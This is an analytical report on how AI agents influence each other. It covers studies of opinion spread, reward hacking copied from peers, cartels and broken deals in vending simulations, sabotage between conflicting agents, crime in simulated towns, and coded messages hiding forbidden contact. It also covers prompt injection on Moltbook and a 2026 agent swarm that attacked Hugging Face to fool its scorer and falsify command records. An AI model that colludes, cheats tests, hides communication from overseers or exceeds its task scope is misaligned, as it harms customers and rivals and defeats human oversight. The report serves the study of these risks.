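The first average includes the extremists' own answers, which account for some of the shift. The average starting answer was about 4.1 points away from theirs, so the five extremists raised the average by 5 × 4.1/104, or 0.20. That is about 7 per cent of the shift for the first three models and 22 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, so most of the change took place among the ordinary agents.

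It is less certain that the extremists caused it. The researchers compared the agents' final answers with their answers to a questionnaire from before they interacted, but never ran the opinion scenarios without extremists. Between the two questionnaires, the ordinary agents read descriptions of their social surroundings and wrote diaries about their beliefs, which alone could have changed some answers.

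A financial-crisis scenario adds to the doubt. The ordinary DeepSeek agents moved an average of 2.79 points towards panic with one extremist, 2.80 with five and 2.76 with ten. If the extremists were responsible, one would expect ten of them to cause a larger shift than one. However, the simulation carried the extremists' message along the network, so a single source may have been enough to reach everyone. A run with no extremists would show whether the extremists caused the shift.

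Sonnet 4.6's figure is low because its agents went back most of the way after a large initial move. They shifted 2.53 points in the first round, nearly as far as the other models' agents, and reversed over the next four. The other three models settled at their new positions within two rounds. A test that ended after the first round would have found little difference between the four.

The researchers also had the agents play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours, this time with a comparison run without extremists. Cooperation among GPT-5.5 agents fell from 95.4 to 83.0 per cent when five agents always defected. If those five had about six neighbours each, they made 30 of the 624 moves in a round, and their own defections explain about 4.6 points of the drop. Their opponents could account for at most another 4.6 points by defecting in self-defence. The remaining 3 points or so must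 come from ordinary agents defecting against each other. If these averages are reliable, defection did spread among ordinary agents, but this explains much less than the full 12.4-point drop.

### Groups that split

A persistent minority can also polarise a group. In *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026) simulated a network in which agents write posts and update their opinions after reading their neighbours' posts. Each opinion is a number from −1 to 1. Each agent has a fixed level of stubbornness and a fixed activity level that determines how often it posts.

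They measure polarisation as the variance of the opinions (the average squared distance from the group's mean) and extremisation as the opinions' average distance from zero. If every agent is at 0.9, polarisation is 0 and extremisation is 0.9, so a group can be extreme without being divided. If half the agents are at 0.5 and half at −0.5, polarisation is 0.25 and extremisation is 0.5.

The manipulators in this model are existing members of the network. The attacker moves each one to the extreme end of the side it already favours and makes it post more often. One selection method identifies communities, starts with those that are large and still moderate, and alternates between the two sides. Within each community, it picks agents that already agree with their neighbours and have many followers. The attacker thus hardens both sides without having to convert anyone from one to the other.

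Even a few well-placed manipulators noticeably increased both measures. Part of that rise is automatic because, as with the five extremists, the averages cover the whole network, including the manipulators that the attacker moved to the ends of the scale.

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues tried two kinds of defence. The first assigned particular users to argue against the manipulation, but it helped only when the intervention was so strong that it may be unrealistic. The second worked better. It changed who saw which posts, who was connected to whom, or how active users were. Neither generally returned polarisation to its level before the attack. Sending in moderates after signs of manipulation appear will therefore probably not be enough.

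### A shortcut marked as accepted

All this evidence except the prisoner's dilemma concerns opinions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents also copy rule-breaking. Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means satisfying the literal test of a task while missing its purpose.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. An agent that couldn't finish honestly was supposed to stop and explain why. In teams, a shared file showed what each teammate had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check marked any code that passed the tests as accepted, including code that cheated.

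In teams of GPT-5.6 Luna agents, 94 per cent of those that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The gap probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat. The teams produced their own records, so agents that saw a cheat were more likely to have a problem on which cheating was easy, and may have cheated in the previous round themselves.

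The results from planted records are a better guide. A planted record of one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. In Granovetter's terms, about 44 per cent of the Luna agents behaved as if they had a threshold of 0 and another 52 per cent as if they had a threshold of 1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

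This looks more like following a precedent than conformity in the strict sense, because one cheat in a team is not a majority. Vaid suggests that the label works as permission, and one result supports this strongly. When lone agents were merely told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that saw an empty record without that sentence.

But permission can't be the whole explanation. When agents read an added line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, 68 per cent still copied it, down from 96. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. Agents can still learn a way past the test from a rejected cheat. Removing rejected cheats from the record would probably be safer than labelling them, but nobody has tested this.

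Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents whose first record had been empty. The gap mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, with rates of 39 and 32 per cent.

Vaid then placed one persistent cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the code of six neighbours without any labels. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. Most of the early cheating must have had a cause other than the planted cheater, which had only six neighbours, because 11 per cent of the roughly 190 agents free to choose in each network is about 21 agents. The most likely cause is the sight of honest colleagues failing. In a separate test, six failing teammates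 raised cheating from 0 to 14 per cent with no cheating in view. On the second problem in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread also depends heavily on the task.

Warnings helped if they came early. When the record carried no labels, cheating fell from 54 of 84 agents to 18 if an honest agent sent a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule. After the system had marked the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite such a warning.

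### Why copies fail together

Agents can also make the same choice without seeing each other's choices. Anthropic points out that agents differ only in their model, the software around them and their context. When these are alike, the agents act alike, even with an enormous range of options. That is why most of the agents asked to build a game gave their branch of the code the same name.

In a writers' workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When asked to build something impressive, over half the agents in one swarm chose either a program that draws images by tracing rays of light or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

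Similar choices matter most when something goes wrong. Suppose that ten agents each have a 5 per cent chance of making a certain mistake. The average number of agents that make it is 0.5, whether or not they are alike. But the chance that more than half of them make it is about three in a million if they err independently, and 5 per cent if they are perfect copies in identical situations.

Anthropic saw this happen when agents had to share a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they all decided to submit requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. The strategy might have helped any one agent if the others had submitted requests less often.

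Thresholds also work differently among copies. Granovetter's chain depends on agents having different thresholds, because each agent that joins sets off another that is slightly more cautious. If 100 copies all have a threshold of 3, two rule-breakers from outside will have no effect, and a third will bring in all 100 at once. A company that tests such a group with one or two rule-breakers would see no sign of danger. Anthropic expects less uniformity in real deployments than in its experiments, because real deployments will have more varied contexts and several kinds of model.

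### Organisations that work around their objectors

A group can do what many of its members refuse to do. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with organisations of agents running on the same model, across 12 tasks. Two were programming tasks, including a version of the sepsis problem. The other ten were requests to a consultancy for a business plan, and were based on real cases in which American regulators had accused companies of breaking the law, such as a bank that increased its profits through discriminatory lending.

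In the consultancy, agents in roles such as manager, specialist and intern e-mailed one another and produced a joint proposal. Another model graded each proposal for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7, using standards adapted from the document that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. For Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than organisations, but the organisations did better on business goals.

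Single agents refused more often than organisations, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. The gap was still 2.27 points after the researchers removed all refusals, so refusals explain only part of it. When asked for a plan to expand a social media company, single agents averaged 6.53 and organisations 3.41. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing where they came from found the same gap, though their scores agreed only moderately with the model's.

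The other agents stopped e-mailing those that refused and continued with whoever was willing. Suppose that each agent, acting alone, would refuse half of all harmful requests. If four such agents decide independently and any willing one can carry on without the others, the group refuses only one request in 16, even though no agent has changed another's mind.

An agent that refuses therefore has much less influence than one that holds stubbornly to an opinion. The extremists among the 104 agents kept their audience because the network continued to deliver their message, while the objectors in the consultancy lost theirs as soon as they became inconvenient.

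Part of the gap arose because agents with a narrow task focused on that task and overlooked the ethical limits on the whole project, as the sepsis teams also did. Shen and colleagues claim only that realistic cases of this kind exist, not that every model shows the gap. Simple forms of review by other agents failed to close it. Under a stricter rule, any refusal would halt the project until a person had looked at it. This would prevent other agents from working around an objector, but it would also let one mistaken agent hold up everyone else.

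## Exploitation, price-fixing and sabotage between agents

All the agents in the consultancy worked on the same business plan, but agents that act for different owners often have conflicting goals. These conflicts can lead one agent to exploit another, several to collude against outsiders, or agents to fight each other, with different people bearing the loss in each case.

Suppose two online shops buy the same lamp for $10 wholesale, and each lets an agent set its prices. If one agent persuades the other to charge $15 and then quietly charges $14, it takes the other shop's customers. If both agents charge $15, the shops profit at their customers' expense. If each agent keeps taking down the other's listings, both shops lose their sales and customers can't buy the lamp.

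An owner is likely to notice lost customers or missing listings. But collusion shows up in the owners' accounts as healthy profit, so they have little reason to investigate, and customers can't see the agents' messages.

### Why a price floor pays

Economists study price competition with the Bertrand game, in which several sellers offer the same product, each sets a price, and every customer buys from the cheapest. Suppose three sellers each pay a wholesale cost of $10 per item, and 90 customers will each buy one item at any price up to $15. If all three sellers charge $15, each sells 30 items and earns 30 × $5 = $150. A seller that drops its price to $14.99 gets all 90 customers and earns 90 × $4.99 = $449.10. The others then have a reason to charge $14.98, and the undercutting continues until the price is close to $10 and the sellers earn almost nothing.

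If the sellers agree on a price floor of $15 and keep to it, they share $450 each round. The customers pay $450 more than they would at $10.

Each seller can still gain by breaking the agreement, so it will hold only if future profits matter enough. Suppose that after any breach everyone charges $10 for good, and that δ is the chance of another round after each one. Keeping the agreement is worth 150(1 + δ + δ² + …) = 150/(1 − δ), while breaking it brings in about 450 once. Keeping it pays if

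150/(1 − δ) > 450, which means δ > 2/3.

With n sellers, the condition is δ > 1 − 1/n. Eight sellers would need a chance of more than 7/8, so in theory larger groups find it harder to collude.

Anthropic ran games of this kind with three to eight agents. Each agent had the same wholesale cost of 10 and aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents could send private messages, they started to collude almost at once. In the first round, one told the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

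Anthropic then removed all direct communication, leaving only a public board that listed everyone's prices. The agents matched each other's prices to the penny, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. But identical prices alone don't prove collusion, because a price war also ends with identical prices. It matters more how high the prices are. Matching at $15 costs the 90 customers $450 in total, while matching at $10.01 costs them 90 cents. Anthropic doesn't report the prices, profits or number of games for this version, so the evidence is much weaker than for the explicit agreements.

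If the agents did charge the same high price, blocking their messages would remove the proof of collusion but not the harm to buyers. Competition law mostly punishes agreements, and sellers that only follow each other's public prices are usually within the law. Agents running on the same model tend to make similar choices, so they might even reach the same high price without looking at the board.

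Similarity between agents can also ruin a profitable arrangement. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply cut their total reward.

### Vending machines at the same location

Vending-Bench 2 is a test from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety. According to TechFeed, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The model is scored only on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can e-mail, trade with and pay one another.

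Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs says that Opus 4.6 and two later models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, all formed cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. The cartels and lies about refunds cost customers money, and the pressure over supplies cost rivals money.

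Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often. It also earned less, though its honesty probably explains at most part of the difference. Andon Labs's explanation is that, at its highest setting, Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that it had to summarise its context more than twice as often, and so forgot more. At a lower setting it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a return to the older tactics. Fable 5 invented a cheaper offer when negotiating with a supplier, and planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could control the competitor's prices. It was the only model to initiate price collusion in an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations at Andon Labs. These changes between models from one company suggest that training strongly affects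 such conduct, but they don't show which part of training is responsible.

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines in a simulation. The agents knew that their rivals were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 proposed or joined several such schemes. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds. Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could break the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed minimum prices again.

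A seller that falsely promises to fix prices is exploiting its rivals, although it appears to be colluding with them. In the Bertrand example, if two sellers keep to the $15 floor and the third secretly charges $14, the third earns 90 × 4 = $360 and the others earn nothing. Customers pay $90 less in total than if all three had charged $15. A count of broken truces therefore measures harm to rivals, and customers would have been worse off if Opus 5 had kept its promises.

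It isn't clear that breaking deals was profitable. TechFeed explains that Opus 5's average balance of $11,182 comes from five runs without rival agents, so it had no truces to break, though lies to suppliers may still have helped. Vending Times gives the figure as Opus 5's average in this competition, the highest of the three, and *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* attributes the same record to lies and broken deals. In the Arena, GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400, just ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000, while Kimi K3 had about $3,200.

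TechFeed also notes that Anthropic had just announced Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings can be true, because a model that seldom deceives people in ordinary tests may do so more often when it has rivals and its only measure of success is money.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

In Anthropic's conflict experiment, which involved no money, three copies of one model had an ordinary programming job. Each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different programming language from the other two, and at first none knew that the others existed. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. It ran 120 episodes of up to four hours for each model.

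Each agent was only following its own instructions, but with every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another, sometimes in disguise.

Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups. Some conflicts ended by force, when one agent shut the others out of the system. Others ended in passivity, when all but one gave up, or in a truce, when all agreed to stop. The rest remained unresolved. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unresolved. Agents on Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of episodes, and most conflicts between agents on Opus 4.8 or the Mythos models ended within two hours.

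The 98 per cent figure describes only how the episodes ended. Agents on the Mythos models often locked the others out first and agreed a truce afterwards. One Mythos Preview agent considered cutting off the others' access, noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", and weighed it against an endless fight that would make the system unusable. More capable models can use force sooner and more effectively, so on a system that people depend on, they could do damage well before agreeing a truce.

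In the better truces, the agents realised they had conflicting orders, apologised, removed their sabotage and asked for a person to intervene. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead held a contest to see which language produced the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and warned itself not to be "seen as metric shopping". The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

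At most one of the three owners could get the language they wanted. The hours of sabotage were still wasteful, and they meet the technical definition of conflict used by Hammond and colleagues, because whatever the result, everyone would have been better off reaching it without them. But a truce may also be unfair to the owners. Those whose agents lost the contest had never agreed to it, and if the Rust agent did bias the rules in its own favour, it exploited them.

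### Ten agents in a town

Emergence AI studied competing agents for much longer. The New York start-up develops AI agents and sells software to businesses, which gives it a commercial interest in what people believe about agents. But it published the prompts and logs of its first study, so other researchers can check them.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns for up to 15 days. Each town had ten agents with roles such as engineer or conflict mediator, over 40 places to visit and more than 120 tools. Agents could die if they ran out of energy or the others voted to remove them, and a proposal needed 70 per cent support to pass. The rules forbade theft, violence and arson, but the agents had tools for all three. Four of the towns each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth mixed the four models.

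The table counts punches, thefts and acts of arson as crimes. The crime figures for Gemini, Grok and Claude come from SAN's *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation*. The other two crime figures come from Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026), a republished blog post, and are less certain.

| Town | Agents alive at the end (of 10) | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
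| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within four days) | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within about a week) | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |

The Gemini and Grok agents committed crimes at nearly the same rate, although press reports presented Grok's town as the most violent. The Gemini agents committed 683 crimes in 150 agent-days, or about 4.6 per agent per day. The Grok agents committed 183 in at most 40 agent-days, which is also about 4.6. Unlike the Grok agents, the Gemini agents kept themselves supplied with energy while robbing and attacking each other.

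A low crime count doesn't prove that a society is healthy. The GPT-5-mini agents talked about cooperating but ran out of energy. In the Claude town, 98 per cent of 332 votes were in favour, and Akkil and colleagues treat approval rates above 85 per cent as a sign of rubber-stamping. A town that approves almost every proposal will stay peaceful only until someone proposes something harmful.

Verdict reported that Claude agents committed theft and intimidation in the mixed town, although agents on the same model had committed no crimes in their own town. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the population around it. That is plausible, but the mixed town had only ten agents from four models, an average of two or three per model. The Claude agents may have copied their neighbours, or stolen because neighbours had robbed them and they were about to run out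 of energy. In either case, testing Claude among its own copies would have missed the problem.

Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, but the deaths of seven of the ten agents might explain the levelling off just as well.

Each town had several runs, and Akkil and colleagues say the broad outcomes were consistent but the numbers varied. The published figures come from one representative run per town, so small differences between towns mean little.

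### The second set of towns

Emergence AI released the results of a second study, Emergence World 2, in September 2026. It had eight towns. Seven ran on one model each (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5), and the eighth ran on a mix of models. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* lists all eight. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) gives seven, probably because it leaves out the mixed town.

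The towns had their own currency, which agents needed to buy energy. Agents could earn this money through work that the community approved by vote, or they could steal it. An agent whose energy stayed at zero for 24 hours disappeared from the simulation for good. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) reports that after a few quiet days, the researchers began to attack the towns with false messages.

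On day 4, messages in the agents' mailboxes and on the town notice board offered free currency for running some code. According to 24tv.ua's *Чат-боти створили власну мову й приховують свої розмови від спостерігачів*, ten agents fell for the offer, then leaked information, transferred money, damaged databases and drew in others, and the simulated central bank burned down. On day 10, a forged notice from the town hall claimed that human lawmakers planned to shut the town down. Barkley reports that agents who believed a shutdown was possible explored ways to survive deletion.

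Agents also accepted false information from each other without checking it, and in one town they voted to "kill" another agent. Barkley doesn't say whether the false information led to the vote. If it did, this was a serious case of manipulation, in which a lie turned a group against one of its members. Otherwise, the vote may have been much less sinister than "kill" suggests, since removal by vote was an ordinary penalty in the first study. In that study's mixed town, one agent voted to remove both itself and its partner after the two had committed arson.

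The clearest case of collusion against the researchers came from the Claude town. Actualno's *Нова притеснителна симулация* reports that the agents decided the fastest way to grow their economy was to contact people outside the simulation, which the researchers had forbidden. The agents carried on, but stopped using the word "contact" and put their messages in code.

Emergence AI also reports that people could not understand up to 55 per cent of messages in the Gemini town, 50 per cent in the GPT town and over 40 per cent in the Claude town. This is much weaker evidence of concealment than avoiding a forbidden word while still pursuing the forbidden aim, because any group that works together for long develops its own jargon. For example, the GPT agents used "clean null" to mean that they had checked for a signal and found none.

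All the Grok agents again died on day 4, this time apparently because they failed to cooperate and ran out of energy. The two studies used different versions of the models, so their results can't show whether any company's agents had improved.

### How much the instructions explain

One objection is that the researchers gave many of these agents a reason to misbehave. The pricing agents had to maximise profit, the vending agents' success depended only on their bank balance, and the agents in the towns had to survive. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* asks whether agents would behave this way in the real world.

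Real users give similar instructions, at least about money. Someone who has an agent run a shop will ask it to make a profit and probably won't think to forbid it from forming a cartel. TechRepublic warns that an agent with a hard business target and no effective way to refer problems to a person may learn that complaints and ethical limits make no difference. Instructions to survive are less common, but some owners threaten agents with replacement, as AE Studio did in its password test.

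The instructions also can't fully explain the behaviour, since agents with the same instructions behaved very differently. Under the same rules, Gemini agents committed 683 crimes in their own town while Claude agents committed none in theirs, and Opus 4.8 mostly gave up the dishonest tactics that Fable 5 later revived. The instructions create an incentive to misbehave, but whether an agent does so also depends on its model and, judging by the mixed town, on the other agents.

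The objection is stronger when these results are used to predict how often real agents will misbehave. The towns gave agents a ready-made tool for theft, and the vending agents did not face real courts or angry customers. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* also reports that the models knew they were in a simulation. An agent that thinks it is playing a game may regard breaking a truce as fair play, as poker players regard bluffing.

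The objection hardly applies to Anthropic's conflict experiment. Those agents were not told to win, earn money or survive, and a user could easily have given any one of their tasks to an agent in everyday use. They started sabotaging each other simply because something was blocking their work.

Emergence AI's first study suggests that owners can't reliably prevent such behaviour by adding a rule against it. Its agents saw the ban on theft in the town's constitution, in their own instructions and in the description of the tool for stealing. The Claude agents obeyed it in their own town, but the Gemini agents were still breaking the rules on the last day.

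## Documented cases: Moltbook and the agent swarms of 2026

Researchers built the towns, games and vending machines to watch agents interact. Four cases from 2026 show what agents did when nobody had set out to study how they influenced each other. Agents met on Moltbook, a public forum. Agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to communicate in the attack on Hugging Face, on a neglected German wiki and in tests by the UK AI Security Institute.

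### A forum for agents

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026. It resembles the discussion site Reddit, except that only agents are supposed to post, comment and vote, while people watch. A person has to set up each agent, which then checks the forum about every half-hour. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, so they have lasting memory and can carry what they read into other work. Meta bought the site in March.

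In early June, Moltbook claimed 2.9 million registered agents, but it had verified only about 207,000 of them, or 7 per cent, through a human owner. In February, when the site counted 1.5 million agents, the security firm Wiz found that they belonged to 17,000 people, an average of 88 each, so one person could easily make an opinion look widely held.

Journalists mostly wrote about the strangest posts, in which agents discussed forming unions or urged each other to invent an encrypted language. *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, gives a better idea of the forum as a whole. Simula's Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam had a tool collecting Moltbook posts within four days of the launch.

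Over 2 per cent of the content was attempted manipulation through instructions hidden in harmless-looking text. Nearly 20 per cent of the posts were about cryptocurrency or AI-driven finance. Experiments and manipulation were most common at first, and spam and cryptocurrency later took up more of the forum. Some agents launched digital coins and promoted them in ways that resembled a pump-and-dump scheme, in which promoters drive up the price and then sell.

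An agent that reads 20 posts every half-hour sees 960 a day. At a rate of 2 per cent, about 19 of these contain hidden instructions, or 576 over 30 days. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would work in that time is 1 − 0.999⁵⁷⁶, or about 44 per cent. The true risk could be much lower, because an agent that ignores one such post will probably ignore others like it.

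Simula's figures cover attempts and don't show how many agents obeyed, and the mind viruses that Papadopoulos and colleagues found on Moltbook had not spread far. These findings don't support Gautam's claim that the agents are naive and do what they are told.

### How much of Moltbook people wrote

Simula's researchers name "AdolfHitler" and "TheHackerMan" as the most prolific manipulators on the forum. According to Riegler, people had instructed these agents to behave that way. He sees people manipulating agents as well as agents manipulating each other.

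People could also post directly, as Wired journalist Reece Rogers did by copying the commands that agents use. At the end of January, 404 Media reported that an unsecured database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. The Verge linked several prominent accounts to people with something to promote, and The Mac Observer concluded that people had directly produced most of the viral screenshots.

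In February, Moltbook added a puzzle that language models can solve much faster than people can. Passing it is weak evidence of who is behind a post, since a person can have a model solve the puzzle. Even a perfect check would prove only that a model wrote the text, not whether the model's owner told it what to write.

The Economist suggested a third possibility, besides human authors and agents with ideas of their own. The agents may have been reproducing patterns from their training data, which contains many social-media conversations. Their invented religion, Crustafarianism, might be an example. It has a church and rituals, but an agent that adds a prayer to a page of prayers is continuing a pattern in text, as language models normally do. To show that the religion had spread in any stronger sense, researchers would have to find agents that took it up after reading about it, kept it in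 their memory and behaved differently elsewhere.

Human involvement makes Moltbook poor evidence that agents develop extreme ideas on their own. Agents that read the forum are still at risk, because a hidden instruction works the same way whether a human or an agent wrote it.

### The swarm that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit security flaws by starting tens of thousands of agents on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It meant each agent to work alone, but some discovered they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

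These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a 91-page report published on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report (Fortune, 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. It also set the period they could examine and could remove confidential details. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models.

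The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. About 5 per cent of the attacking agents ran on the same model, and METR found that the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents it was analysing. METR's counts of messages are therefore more reliable than its descriptions of why agents acted. Nearly all the other attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test.

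ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents stuck on such a task tended to look for a way to cheat, and one of them posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They soon shared the goal of tricking the program that would score their work. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to find information about how the scoring worked.

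Most of this effort rested on the mistaken belief that the scorer would check the agents' transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its answer improperly. The agents had formed this belief from reading the paper that describes ExploitGym. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. Because OpenAI ran no such check, they could have submitted those answers and passed.

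The agent that started the message board passed this belief on as a fact to a successor with a larger budget, which then directed hundreds of other agents. Agents on the board could not easily find out that the belief was wrong, because an agent stops running once it submits its answer. The belief spread widely and steered their work for days, without any of them needing to lie.

### Did agents join because others had?

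At first about 20 per cent of the agents on the board took part in the attack. After one of them confirmed a way in, the share quickly rose to over 90 per cent. METR bases the second figure on 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, and some of these may have taken part only briefly.

METR's analysis agents sorted the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

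| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Credentials or shared infrastructure | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

METR didn't have time to check this sorting in detail. If it is roughly right, most agents joined because they expected to learn something useful. Only a quarter joined at least partly because another agent had assigned them the work, and about a fifth to help their peers. The agents had learnt of the opportunity from one another, so they still influenced each other, but by passing on useful information.

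At least one agent used the others' conduct to justify its own. It noted that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson takes such reasoning as evidence that bad behaviour spread between agents in the swarm, though he says the strength of this effect is unclear.

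The sudden rise in participation doesn't show whether agents were responding to the attack's success or to the growing number of participants, because they could see both at once. To separate these effects, researchers would have to show new agents the same working method while varying how many peers appeared to be using it. Vaid used planted records to test something similar for cheating on programming problems, and a single accepted cheat was enough to lead many agents to cheat.

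METR could sometimes trace how a habit passed between agents. On 10 July, one agent created a personal inbox on the board because the main list of messages had grown too long. The idea caught on slowly. About eight hours later, another agent looked at a new inbox, reasoned that it would adopt the convention, and made its own.

Agents picked up misconduct in the same way. Several worked out how to falsify the record of their own commands and published their methods for the others. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contain such falsifications, though all the ones METR found were small tests.

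### Agents that gave up their own tasks

The best evidence of persuasion comes from how agents were recruited to run experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks. The coordinating agent often had other agents do the recruiting. These recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and talked them into taking the risk for the group.

One agent promised to take part but then tried to delay by two hours. A recruiter told it that the results could save hundreds of others and that it had nothing to lose, since it had already seen its answer improperly and would fail anyway. The message ended with "please honor commit". In its reasoning, the agent wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but it concluded, "We'll honor." METR isn't certain that the agent went through with the experiment.

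Another agent had a very large budget left and worried about wasting it. Other agents urged it to go ahead, and it decided the sacrifice was rational because its prospects were probably already close to zero.

This only partly fits the definition of manipulation. The recruiters used pressure, but they also gave a reason that they apparently believed. The reason was false, because OpenAI wasn't checking how agents had obtained their answers. An agent that gave up its task may therefore have lost a pass it would otherwise have received. The group stood to gain from that loss because of a mistake that recruiter and recruit shared.

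Some agents also deferred to the group without much argument. The agent that had tried to delay wrote early on, "We should obey collective." Anderson reports that OpenAI partly blames this deference on subagent training, in which a model learns to work under another agent that assigns tasks. This is plausible because an assignment on the board would have looked much like the orders such a model learns to follow. One researcher told METR that the agents had sometimes trained to collaborate, but investigating this was outside METR's remit. Comparing the same model before and after such training would provide better evidence.

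The agents' deference gave the coordinator a great deal of influence. It sent about 10 per cent of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents it chose often passed work on to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had at some point received an assignment that traced back to the coordinator.

Orders had authority only if agents knew who had sent them, but anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posed as another and set off an unwanted action. Others began to sign important messages with cryptographic keys, and at least 19 agents had published keys by the end of that day. One agent considered checking a signature but ran the script without doing so.

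### The board that came back

OpenAI's technical report traces the message board to May, two months before the attack. On 12 May, an agent in training couldn't get a file it needed, so it left a note in the software store asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found notes of this kind the next day and began to add their own.

OpenAI missed several chances to act. On 27 June, an alert led staff to agents using the store as a message board, but those on duty advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use made the store unavailable. OpenAI took it offline, switched to a fresh copy on 6 July, which erased all the messages, and resumed its tests the next day. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand how significant the agents' communication was.

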